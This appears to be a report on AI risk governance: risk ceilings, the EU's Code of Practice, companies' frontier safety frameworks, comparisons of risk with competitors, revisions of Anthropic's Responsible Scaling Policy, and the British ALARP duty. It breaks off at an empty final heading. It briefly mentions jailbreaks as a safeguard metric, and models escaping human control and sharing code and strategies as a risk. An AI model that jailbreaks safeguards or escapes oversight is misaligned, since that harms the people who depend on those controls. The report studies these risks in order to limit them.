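In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued for limiting AI risk directly. Under their example threshold, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because the public cares about the damage, not a model's test score. A risk threshold also lets the developer choose how to comply, whether through better safeguards, a weaker model or fewer users.

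Campos and colleagues worked out how staff could apply such a limit from day to day. They start with a risk tolerance, preferably stated as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a probability attached to a described event, such as a 10 percent yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That example is lenient, since it implies a 65 percent chance over ten years. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, and developers should publish their own until then.

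The developer then translates the tolerance into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a capability test, and a key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Experts map the steps by which a model could cause harm, estimate the probability of each, and use these estimates to calculate the level of control that each level of capability requires. If the developer can't reach the required level of control, it must pause development.

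*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* illustrates this with invented numbers. If a model solves 60 percent of the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. The paper calls this limit a risk "budget". A developer could divide the budget among capabilities, giving a larger share to cyberattack risks if it wants to concentrate on coding.

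Whether this design resists offsetting depends on which indicators the developer picks. If use of the model grows fivefold, the model still solves 60 percent of the problems and the security level is unchanged, but the yearly chance of damage may be much higher. The same problem affects indicators for controls. Campos and colleagues suggest tracking jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by the model's score on a jailbreak test or by the number of jailbroken interactions per month. The monthly count is better for this purpose because it rises with use.

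Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a developer would sort systems into tiers by expected harm and set precautions for each tier. A system could then move up a tier because more people use it. The developer would still need a top tier that it refuses to enter, since otherwise it could keep increasing risk indefinitely as long as it added precautions each time.

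### The EU's acceptance criteria

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to an official ceiling. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. Signatories promise to decide in advance how they will judge whether a model's severe risks are acceptable, individually and overall. They must leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks.

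Each signatory decides how high this apparent ceiling is. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, and sees the main protection as the requirement that they set it before deciding on a release. The code also requires developers to define risk tiers by capability, but including risk estimates in those tiers is optional. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", so a risk could stay in the same verbal category even if use increased twentyfold.

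The code does cover growth in use in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report if a material change in the model's use, or in the systems that include it, undermines the explanation. A developer could turn this requirement into a real ceiling by including a maximum number of uses among the conditions. Without a stated maximum, the developer has a lot of room to argue that growth wasn't material. Developers also have more time with older models, since the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2027 as the deadline for those released before August 2, 2025.

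### What companies have committed to

Company safety frameworks contain much less than these proposals ask for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

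All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating a risk tolerance, and none gave one as a probability combined with a severity. Some did part of this. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept, so nobody can tell whether a given release would exceed the limit. No company specified a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Nor did any show that its capability thresholds and safeguards would together keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Several compared their risk with their competitors', which makes the limit depend on what others do.

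The scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues judged published documents, and a company may be more or less careful in private than its framework requires. They work at SaferAI and adapted their criteria from a risk management proposal by a team mostly from SaferAI, so companies lost points for not following SaferAI's approach. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding on risk tolerance is easier to trust than the overall ranking, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

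Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores on risk analysis may partly reflect methods that don't yet exist. The lack of methods would excuse a company for failing to prove that it is below a ceiling, but not for failing to set one. To write "we will accept at most a 1 percent chance of this per year", a company has to decide how much risk it is willing to impose on other people, which it can do without forecasting the actual risk.

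### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

A ceiling has little effect if nobody can tell whether the risk is above or below it. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, grants in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to effects on society. But it calls estimating the risk of models with so many uses "a complex and imprecise task". Supporters of ceilings partly agree. Campos and colleagues concede that connecting capabilities to numerical risks is hard with current methods, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues say in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

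One reply is to use capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. This makes sense for testing, since it is easier to find out whether a model can write a working computer virus than to predict how much damage criminals will do with it. But a capability score doesn't change when use grows, so a capability threshold doesn't limit the risk added by wider use, as a ceiling on total risk would. A developer can partly fix this by recording the number of users, the tools and the kinds of customer it assumed when it set the threshold, and treating the threshold as invalid once actual use goes beyond those assumptions.

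A ceiling can also be applied to a range of risk estimates. Suppose experts think a model's rate of serious failure lies somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million uses. A ceiling of 0.5 failures a year would allow 50 million uses a year at the low rate but only half a million at the high rate. If the rule uses the high rate, the developer starts with half a million and can expand if further research lowers that estimate. Uncertainty then costs the developer money, which gives it a reason to study the risk that it would mostly lack under a safeguard rule.

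A stricter version allows no expansion unless the developer provides evidence of safety. If people would notice any failure, then after n uses without one, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Six million uses without a failure would therefore put the rate below about 1 in 2 million, and a ceiling of 0.5 expected failures a year would allow a million uses in the next year. If this were the only evidence, cumulative use could grow by only about 17 percent a year. That may be right for a system that could cause a disaster, but it would be far too slow for most products.

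Nuclear engineers also had too few accidents to estimate risk by counting them, so they used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a disaster into steps to study separately. Suppose 1,000 serious criminals a year try to use a model for a major cyberattack. The filter misses 1 in 100 of them, staff monitoring the system miss 1 in 10 of those, and 1 in 20 of the remaining attackers succeeds. Multiplying these gives 0.05 major attacks a year. A company can test the filter and the monitoring without waiting for an attack, but it would still rely largely on expert judgment to estimate the number of criminals and their chance of success.

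The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the trick that fools the filter also fools the monitors, the answer is 0.5 attacks a year instead of 0.05. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Assuming independence is especially risky for an AI developer that uses similar models to do the work and to check it.

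The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a single risk estimate as exact, particularly for catastrophes that have never happened, but a weaker reason to have no ceiling. A company that releases a model accepts its risk whether or not anyone has estimated it. Using a wide range with a cautious rule at least limits how much that risk can grow while the company doesn't know its size.

### How a biased estimate brings offsetting back

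A ceiling can tempt developers to lower their risk estimates instead of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. If a developer's estimate is exactly at the ceiling but only a fifth of the true risk, the developer is creating five times the permitted risk.

The effect is worst when the developer overestimates a new safeguard. Suppose a model fails seriously once per million uses and is used half a million times a year, which puts it at a ceiling of 0.5 serious failures a year. The developer adds a safeguard and estimates that it cuts failures tenfold, so the rule lets use grow to 5 million. But the safeguard only halves the failure rate. The model now causes 2.5 serious failures a year, five times as many as before, while the developer is in compliance according to its records. If use had stayed at half a million, the safeguard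 would have cut serious failures to 0.25 a year.

Even when a company estimates risk honestly, the models it has in use can be riskier, on average, than it believes. If its estimates are right on average but sometimes too high and sometimes too low, it will hold back the models whose risk it overestimates and release more of those whose risk it underestimates. The category a company assigns to a hazard can also lead it to underestimate the risk. In its safety analysis for the 737 MAX, Boeing rated an unintended activation of the plane's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The software therefore didn't have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. Two crashes in the plane's first two years of service killed 346 people.

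A developer can reduce the bias by choosing its method and safety margin before it knows the test results, and by having someone who gains nothing from the release make the estimate. It should also allow use to expand only in stages, so that an error shows up at 1 million uses instead of 5 million. Early evidence about rare disasters will have to come from the steps that lead up to them. If jailbreaks get past the filter five times as often as the estimate assumed, the permitted use should fall to a fifth until the developer fixes the filter or shows that the rest of its estimate was too pessimistic.

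## Judging risk on its own or relative to competitors

A ceiling on residual risk applies to a developer whatever its rivals do. Many AI companies also consider marginal risk, the risk their model adds to what other developers' systems already pose. If criminals can already download a model that writes working malware, a second model with the same ability may add little risk, so a company can argue that strict safeguards on it would achieve little.

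An estimate of marginal risk depends on the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines, including a world where the user has no AI model, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current model. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, since comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. But they object to using competitors as the baseline, because that baseline changes over time.

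### How a relative limit drifts

Suppose all the models on the market together pose 100 units of risk, and a rule lets each new release raise the current total by up to 10 percent. The first release can take the total to 110 and the second to 121. After ten releases it can reach 259, and after twenty it can reach 673, even if every company follows the rule. If the rule instead limited the total to 10 percent above the original 100, a first release that took it to 110 would use up the whole allowance.

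A moving baseline also spreads behavioral offsetting from one company to the next. When a developer responds to a better safeguard by selling its model for riskier work, the extra risk becomes part of the baseline. Its rivals can then take more risk without improving their own safeguards.

European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

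### Which companies compare themselves with rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors.

| Company | How its framework used the comparison in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
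| OpenAI | Could lower its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer had a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
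| Amazon | Considered whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools |

The first three companies reserved the right to weaken safeguards. The other three include the comparison in their test of whether a model is dangerous, so they might never have to apply a strict safeguard. If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical under a literal reading of Meta's test, because the attack could still occur using the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

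OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but how far it can lower its safeguards still depends on what the least careful company does.

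### When matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged

To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as the company thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise total risk. Companies struggle to establish how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and a company under competitive pressure has a motive to underrate them.

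Whether total risk stays the same depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if the attacker knows that the rival's model would help, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. But a terrorist may have heard only of the famous model, or may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight one. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

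The argument for judging risk relative to competitors mostly fails for accidents, because harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose two companies have the same number of users, and bad health advice from each company's model injures 100 people a year without a safeguard and 10 with one. If only one company has the safeguard, 110 people are injured each year. If that company drops its safeguard to match its rival, the total rises to 200, even though its model is no worse than its rival's.

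The same applies to loss of control, since every extra model that might escape human control raises the chance that at least one will. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would further increase the combined danger. The relative argument is therefore convincing only in narrow cases, such as misuse by people who could easily get the same help from an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

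Even accurate assessments could let standards erode. This could happen suddenly, if one company drops a safeguard and the others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. It could also happen slowly, if many companies make small reductions that each look reasonable and nobody adds them up. Slow erosion seems harder to stop because no single decision is alarming enough to attract attention from regulators or journalists.

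### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it reached a level before the required safeguards were in place. The policy made only a narrow exception for competitors. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting government authorities, in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

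Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception. It now applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote and remained there in version 2.2, from May 2025. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The footnote made this otherwise absolute commitment conditional on what competitors did.

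Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still commits on its own to its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters, access controls and security measures. Security strong enough to stop state-level adversaries from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry, as is the requirement to make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

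Williams and Freund also point out that the default has reversed. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and commits to stronger ones if its rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, which it expects to happen often. The weaker safeguards then stay in place, where the old policy would have kept the strict ones.

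The latest version is 3.4, effective July 8, 2026. The revisions since February have been much smaller, and one of them clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. (In October 2026 the company changed the goals in its safety roadmap, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record, but not the policy.) An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the commitments that depend on competitors:

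- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.
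- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay in the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Because the second commitment requires evidence about every relevant competitor, a single careless one releases Anthropic from it.

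"Highly capable" refers to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The first two commitments may therefore apply soon, if they don't already.

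Anthropic also changed who must approve a decision based on marginal risk. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the company's published risk report and then inform the board. If marginal risk is a major reason for a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision.

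This is a real check, but it has gaps. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether marginal risk played a "major" role. The board and trust approve a periodic report rather than each release, so a model could already be in use when they vote.

### The dispute over the change

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a collective-action problem, and Williams and Freund largely accept the reasoning. But it justifies continuing only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add. Any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, so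 outsiders need evidence of that benefit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic raises standards by showing that responsible practices are possible and attract staff and customers. He grants that this works less powerfully for a company that isn't in the lead, but says it still works to some extent.

The other argument for the change is that the old policy discouraged honesty about capabilities. Declaring a threshold met could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to do so. The company's record gives this argument some support. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating research, while conceding that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.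 Nine months later, under the new policy, it declared the revised threshold met.

The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had redefined the threshold and attached weaker obligations to it. A company may find it easier to announce that it has crossed a threshold when the obligations are weaker, but the threshold then protects people less. Strict obligations don't always lead a company to deny that it has crossed a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Opus 4 while still unsure that the model required them, perhaps because the protections were ready.

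The rewrite also did not end disagreement about when Anthropic crosses a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

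Critics object most to the loss of the pause commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund add that the commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning. Admitting high risk in a report while defending a release won't have the same effect. The critics can also point out that Anthropic's remaining unilateral commitments mostly cover protections it already had and work it expected to finish, so it gave up the only promise likely to make it forgo a release.

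Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding the transparency that Anthropic did. The old promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an exception. But to use that exception, Anthropic would have had to point to a specific competitor and publicly acknowledge the overall risk, whereas now it can proceed without invoking any exception.

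Anthropic has since shown that it can slow down alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that its shares rose by about 7 percent after the announcement. This suggests that Anthropic can delay briefly without serious commercial harm, but it doesn't show that the same is true of a long delay. Because the delay was voluntary, it also gives outsiders little assurance about what Anthropic will decide next time.

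### Designs between the two baselines

A company can promise to keep its own residual risk below a stated level whatever others do, and to adopt stricter measures when its rivals do. Version 3.4 has roughly this structure, but its unconditional commitments are mainly to particular safeguards and plans, which don't limit total risk. The conditional ones would be more robust if they took effect once most major developers had comparable safeguards, because one holdout could not then cancel everyone's obligations. Williams and Freund suggest adding commitments small enough for a company to keep even if its rivals don't, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. The main advantage of this design is that a company could adopt all of it immediately, though it could also abandon it later.

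An agreement that binds all frontier developers directly addresses the fear of falling behind. It is the strongest design if it works, but no company can put it in place alone. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model helps to build the next one, while Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives some idea of how much more caution a company may accept when its rivals must accept it too. However, a national law leaves foreign developers free to continue, and negotiators may settle for whatever the least careful participant will tolerate.

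If a rule allows exceptions based on competitors' conduct, someone outside the company should have to approve them. Anthropic's first policy came close by requiring the company to consult governments, but it didn't require their consent. Anthropic's board and trust can refuse consent, but they are part of the company's own governance. An outside approver should see the evidence about the rival's model, reject competitors' conduct as a justification when the risk is an accident or loss of control, and give each exception an expiry date. The approver should also compare the total risk added by all exceptions with a baseline from a fixed date. For example, if total risk may not exceed that baseline by more than 25 percent, a series of releases that each add 10 percent has to stop after the second.

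## Requiring risk to be reduced as far as reasonably practicable

A developer that stays below its risk ceiling and is safer than its rivals could still turn down a cheap safeguard that would prevent a lot of harm. British safety law deals with this by requiring risk to be made "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Anyone who creates a risk has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. This duty applies even to those who are already below a risk limit or have less careful competitors.

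### The Edwards case

The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner died when part of an underground road gave way. According to NEBOSH Revision's *Case Law* (2011), that section had no timber supports, although others did, and the Coal Board thought supporting every road would cost too much for the risk. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

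Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defense only if it proves "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice, so it loses if the evidence is unclear. It must therefore take a safety measure even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk averted.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 placed a similar duty on British employers in general. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which helps enforce it, uses the Edwards test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people wouldn't be.

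### The UK's bands of risk

HSE combines the duty with limits on risk. It published the first version of this scheme in February 1988, in response to a recommendation from Sir Frank Layfield's public inquiry into a new nuclear power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the scheme to other hazards and divides risks into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What the company must do |
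|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though any reasonably practicable measure remains a duty |

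HSE treats these figures as guidelines. It also considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site to be intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

Few British workplaces come near the upper limits on risk. In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, a risk 21 times lower than the limit. The limit would have allowed far more deaths, so it can't explain the low figure. The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) plausibly does, although better technology and the cost of accidents probably helped too.

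The bands don't transfer directly to AI because they mostly limit the risk to each individual, which lets total harm grow with the number of users. A system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would only just reach the limit for members of the public. An AI regulator would need much stricter limits on total harm.

### How to apply the test

For a familiar hazard, a company usually just adopts the safeguards that HSE recognizes as good practice. AI has few of these. For new technology, HSE expects a company to follow whatever good practice exists and then work out from first principles whether it should do more. For an AI developer, the procedure might look like this:

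1. List the ways to reduce the risk, including limits on who may use the system and for what.
2. For each option, estimate the expected yearly harm with and without it. The difference is the option's benefit.
3. Estimate its net cost, including any productivity it directly reduces, minus direct savings such as less damage from accidents. HSE doesn't let a company plead that it can't afford a measure, or count the price of a deluxe version when a standard one would do.
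4. Multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor, and adopt the option unless its cost is higher than the result.
5. Recalculate the remaining options, because each safeguard changes how much harm the next one can prevent.
6. Record every rejected option with its figures and the reason for rejecting it.

In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million so that it could compare deaths with money. The figure reflects what people will pay for small improvements in safety, and is equivalent to £10 for lowering one person's chance of death by 1 in 100,000.

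HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor, but its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The factor rises with the risk, so a company has to spend more to remove the same amount of expected harm from a more dangerous activity.

Suppose an AI system has a 0.4 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, or an expected loss of $40 million a year. A safeguard that costs $40 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent $20 million of expected loss a year, so it costs twice as much as it saves. The developer can reject it at a factor of 1, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At a factor of 3, the developer has to pay up to $60 million a year for this much risk reduction, so it must adopt the safeguard, and the yearly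 chance of the loss falls to 0.2 percent.

### Why the duty needs a ceiling

Now suppose the developer responds by doubling deployment. The yearly chance of the loss would be 0.8 percent without the safeguard and is 0.4 percent with it, the same as before the safeguard was added. The developer has complied with the duty, but the offset fraction is 1.

Growth does make the duty somewhat more demanding. At twice the deployment, the same safeguard prevents $40 million of expected loss, so the developer would have to adopt it even at a factor of 1. Other safeguards that were once too expensive may also pass. But this applies only to safeguards whose cost doesn't grow with use, such as better model training. If twice as much use needs twice as many human reviewers, the cost and the benefit both double and the result of the test doesn't change. Once the developer has adopted every safeguard that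 passes, risk rises in step with use.

Limiting deployment also reduces risk, so it belongs on the list of options, but it would seldom pass the test. With the safeguard in place, doubling deployment adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, or $20 million of expected loss. If the expansion would earn $500 million a year, giving it up would cost 25 times as much as it saves, which is too much even if costs may be up to 10 times the benefit. HSE counts productivity losses that result directly from a safety measure as costs, and a developer would surely argue that lost sales are similar.

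A new safeguard can also give the developer grounds for dropping an old one. Suppose the developer already pays $70 million a year for monitoring, which halves the chance of the $10 billion loss from 0.8 to 0.4 percent. Monitoring then prevents $40 million of expected loss, so at a factor of 3 it is worth up to $120 million and the duty requires it. After the new safeguard halves the risk again, monitoring prevents only $20 million of expected loss and is worth up to $60 million. The developer can argue that monitoring is no longer reasonably practicable, and dropping it would return the risk to 0.4 percent even if use did not grow. HSE's principle that standards should improve or at least stay the same "whenever possible" weighs against dropping it, but HSE also accepts weaker controls when evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought.

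HSE's guidance leaves out some behavioral responses. A railway operator, for example, needn't consider whether higher fares would lead passengers to drive instead, which is more dangerous, because it doesn't control their other reasons for choosing how to travel. HSE thinks the government may properly consider such effects. The exclusion makes sense for a competitor's response to an AI safeguard, but it shouldn't cover the developer's own plans. A developer that intends to double deployment should do the calculation for the doubled deployment before it releases anything.

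Large claimed benefits cause a similar problem. Suppose a model will be in use for a year and has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. A safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $50 billion of expected loss, but would delay release by a month. If the developer claims that the model is worth $1.2 trillion a year to society, the delay costs $100 billion, and at a factor of 3 the developer has to adopt the safeguard. If the developer claims ten times as much, the delay costs $1 trillion, and the developer doesn't have to adopt the safeguard even at a factor of 10. A more optimistic forecast could therefore allow the developer to release the model without reducing the risk.

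HSE doesn't let companies subtract speculative gains, such as a better reputation, from the cost of a safeguard, and a regulator could be equally skeptical of speculative losses from delay. But sometimes the benefits really will be enormous, and then only a ceiling on risk can prevent an extreme one. HSE acknowledges that cost-benefit criteria set no upper limit on risk, and its unacceptable band sets one.

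The table uses the $40 million safeguard again, without the monitoring, and adds a ceiling of 0.5 percent a year. The developer wants to quadruple deployment, and no other safeguard is available.

| Rule | Yearly chance of the loss at current deployment | Yearly chance after as much of the planned growth as the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP with a factor of 3 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Ceiling of 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
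| Both | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The ceiling stops growth at 2.5 times the current deployment. Below the ceiling, the duty requires the developer to halve the risk before expanding, which the ceiling alone wouldn't require. The duty still applies at the ceiling. If someone invents a second safeguard that halves the 0.5 percent risk, the developer has to adopt it if it costs no more than $75 million a year. As with a ceiling alone, the developer could then expand until the risk returned to 0.5 percent.

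### Proposals to use ALARP for AI

The most developed legal proposal concerns the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft required providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable because a company can always add one more safeguard. They recommend a standard of reasonableness and suggest ALARP as a possible compromise between drafts of the Act. They think ALARP suits AI because it can favor safety more heavily as the risk grows, and AI has a "fat tail" of unlikely but very grave harms. The Act as passed requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible".

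Their evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the standard's European version later ruled out economic considerations. Certifiers complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document. This evidence is anecdotal, but it supports the view that a rule against considering costs may just lead companies to hide their cost analysis.

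Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, favor ALARP for a different reason. They argue that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of that outcome would seem infinite and an ordinary risk calculation would no longer work. Under ALARP, whoever is responsible for the risk could still deploy the model once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. But if the loss is infinite, any measure that makes it less likely has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost is grossly disproportionate and the developer could never deploy. The test works only if someone gives extinction a finite value, or sets a probability above which deployment is forbidden and another below which it needs no further justification.

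Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, whose team includes HSE staff, applied the principle to a machine-learning model that looks for defects in X-rays of welds. They compared human inspection, full automation, and a hybrid in which a person checks welds that the model flags for the more serious defects. If the three kinds of defect they studied were equally common, the hybrid had the lowest expected cost when more than about 84.5 percent of welds were sound. With more defects, human inspection was better because the model sometimes missed them. (The comparison assumed that human inspectors never make mistakes.)

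The study also calculated how much further testing of the model would be worth. For 100 X-rays showing one serious type of defect, the value was at most £5,107. It treated the risk as ALARP once testing would cost more than it was worth, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. With a factor of 3, the gross disproportion test would require the company to spend up to about £15,300. The difference shows how easily an ALARP calculation can lose its bias toward safety. The study also shows that the calculation is feasible for a narrow task with a few known ways to fail, but a general-purpose model would be much harder.

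Ziosi and colleagues are more skeptical of the calculation. They list ALARP among the established ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify. They also report that Meta's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks made limited reference to weighing benefits against risks. Such weighing falls short of ALARP because it doesn't require a developer to adopt every safeguard that passes the cost test.

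### When the figures are uncertain

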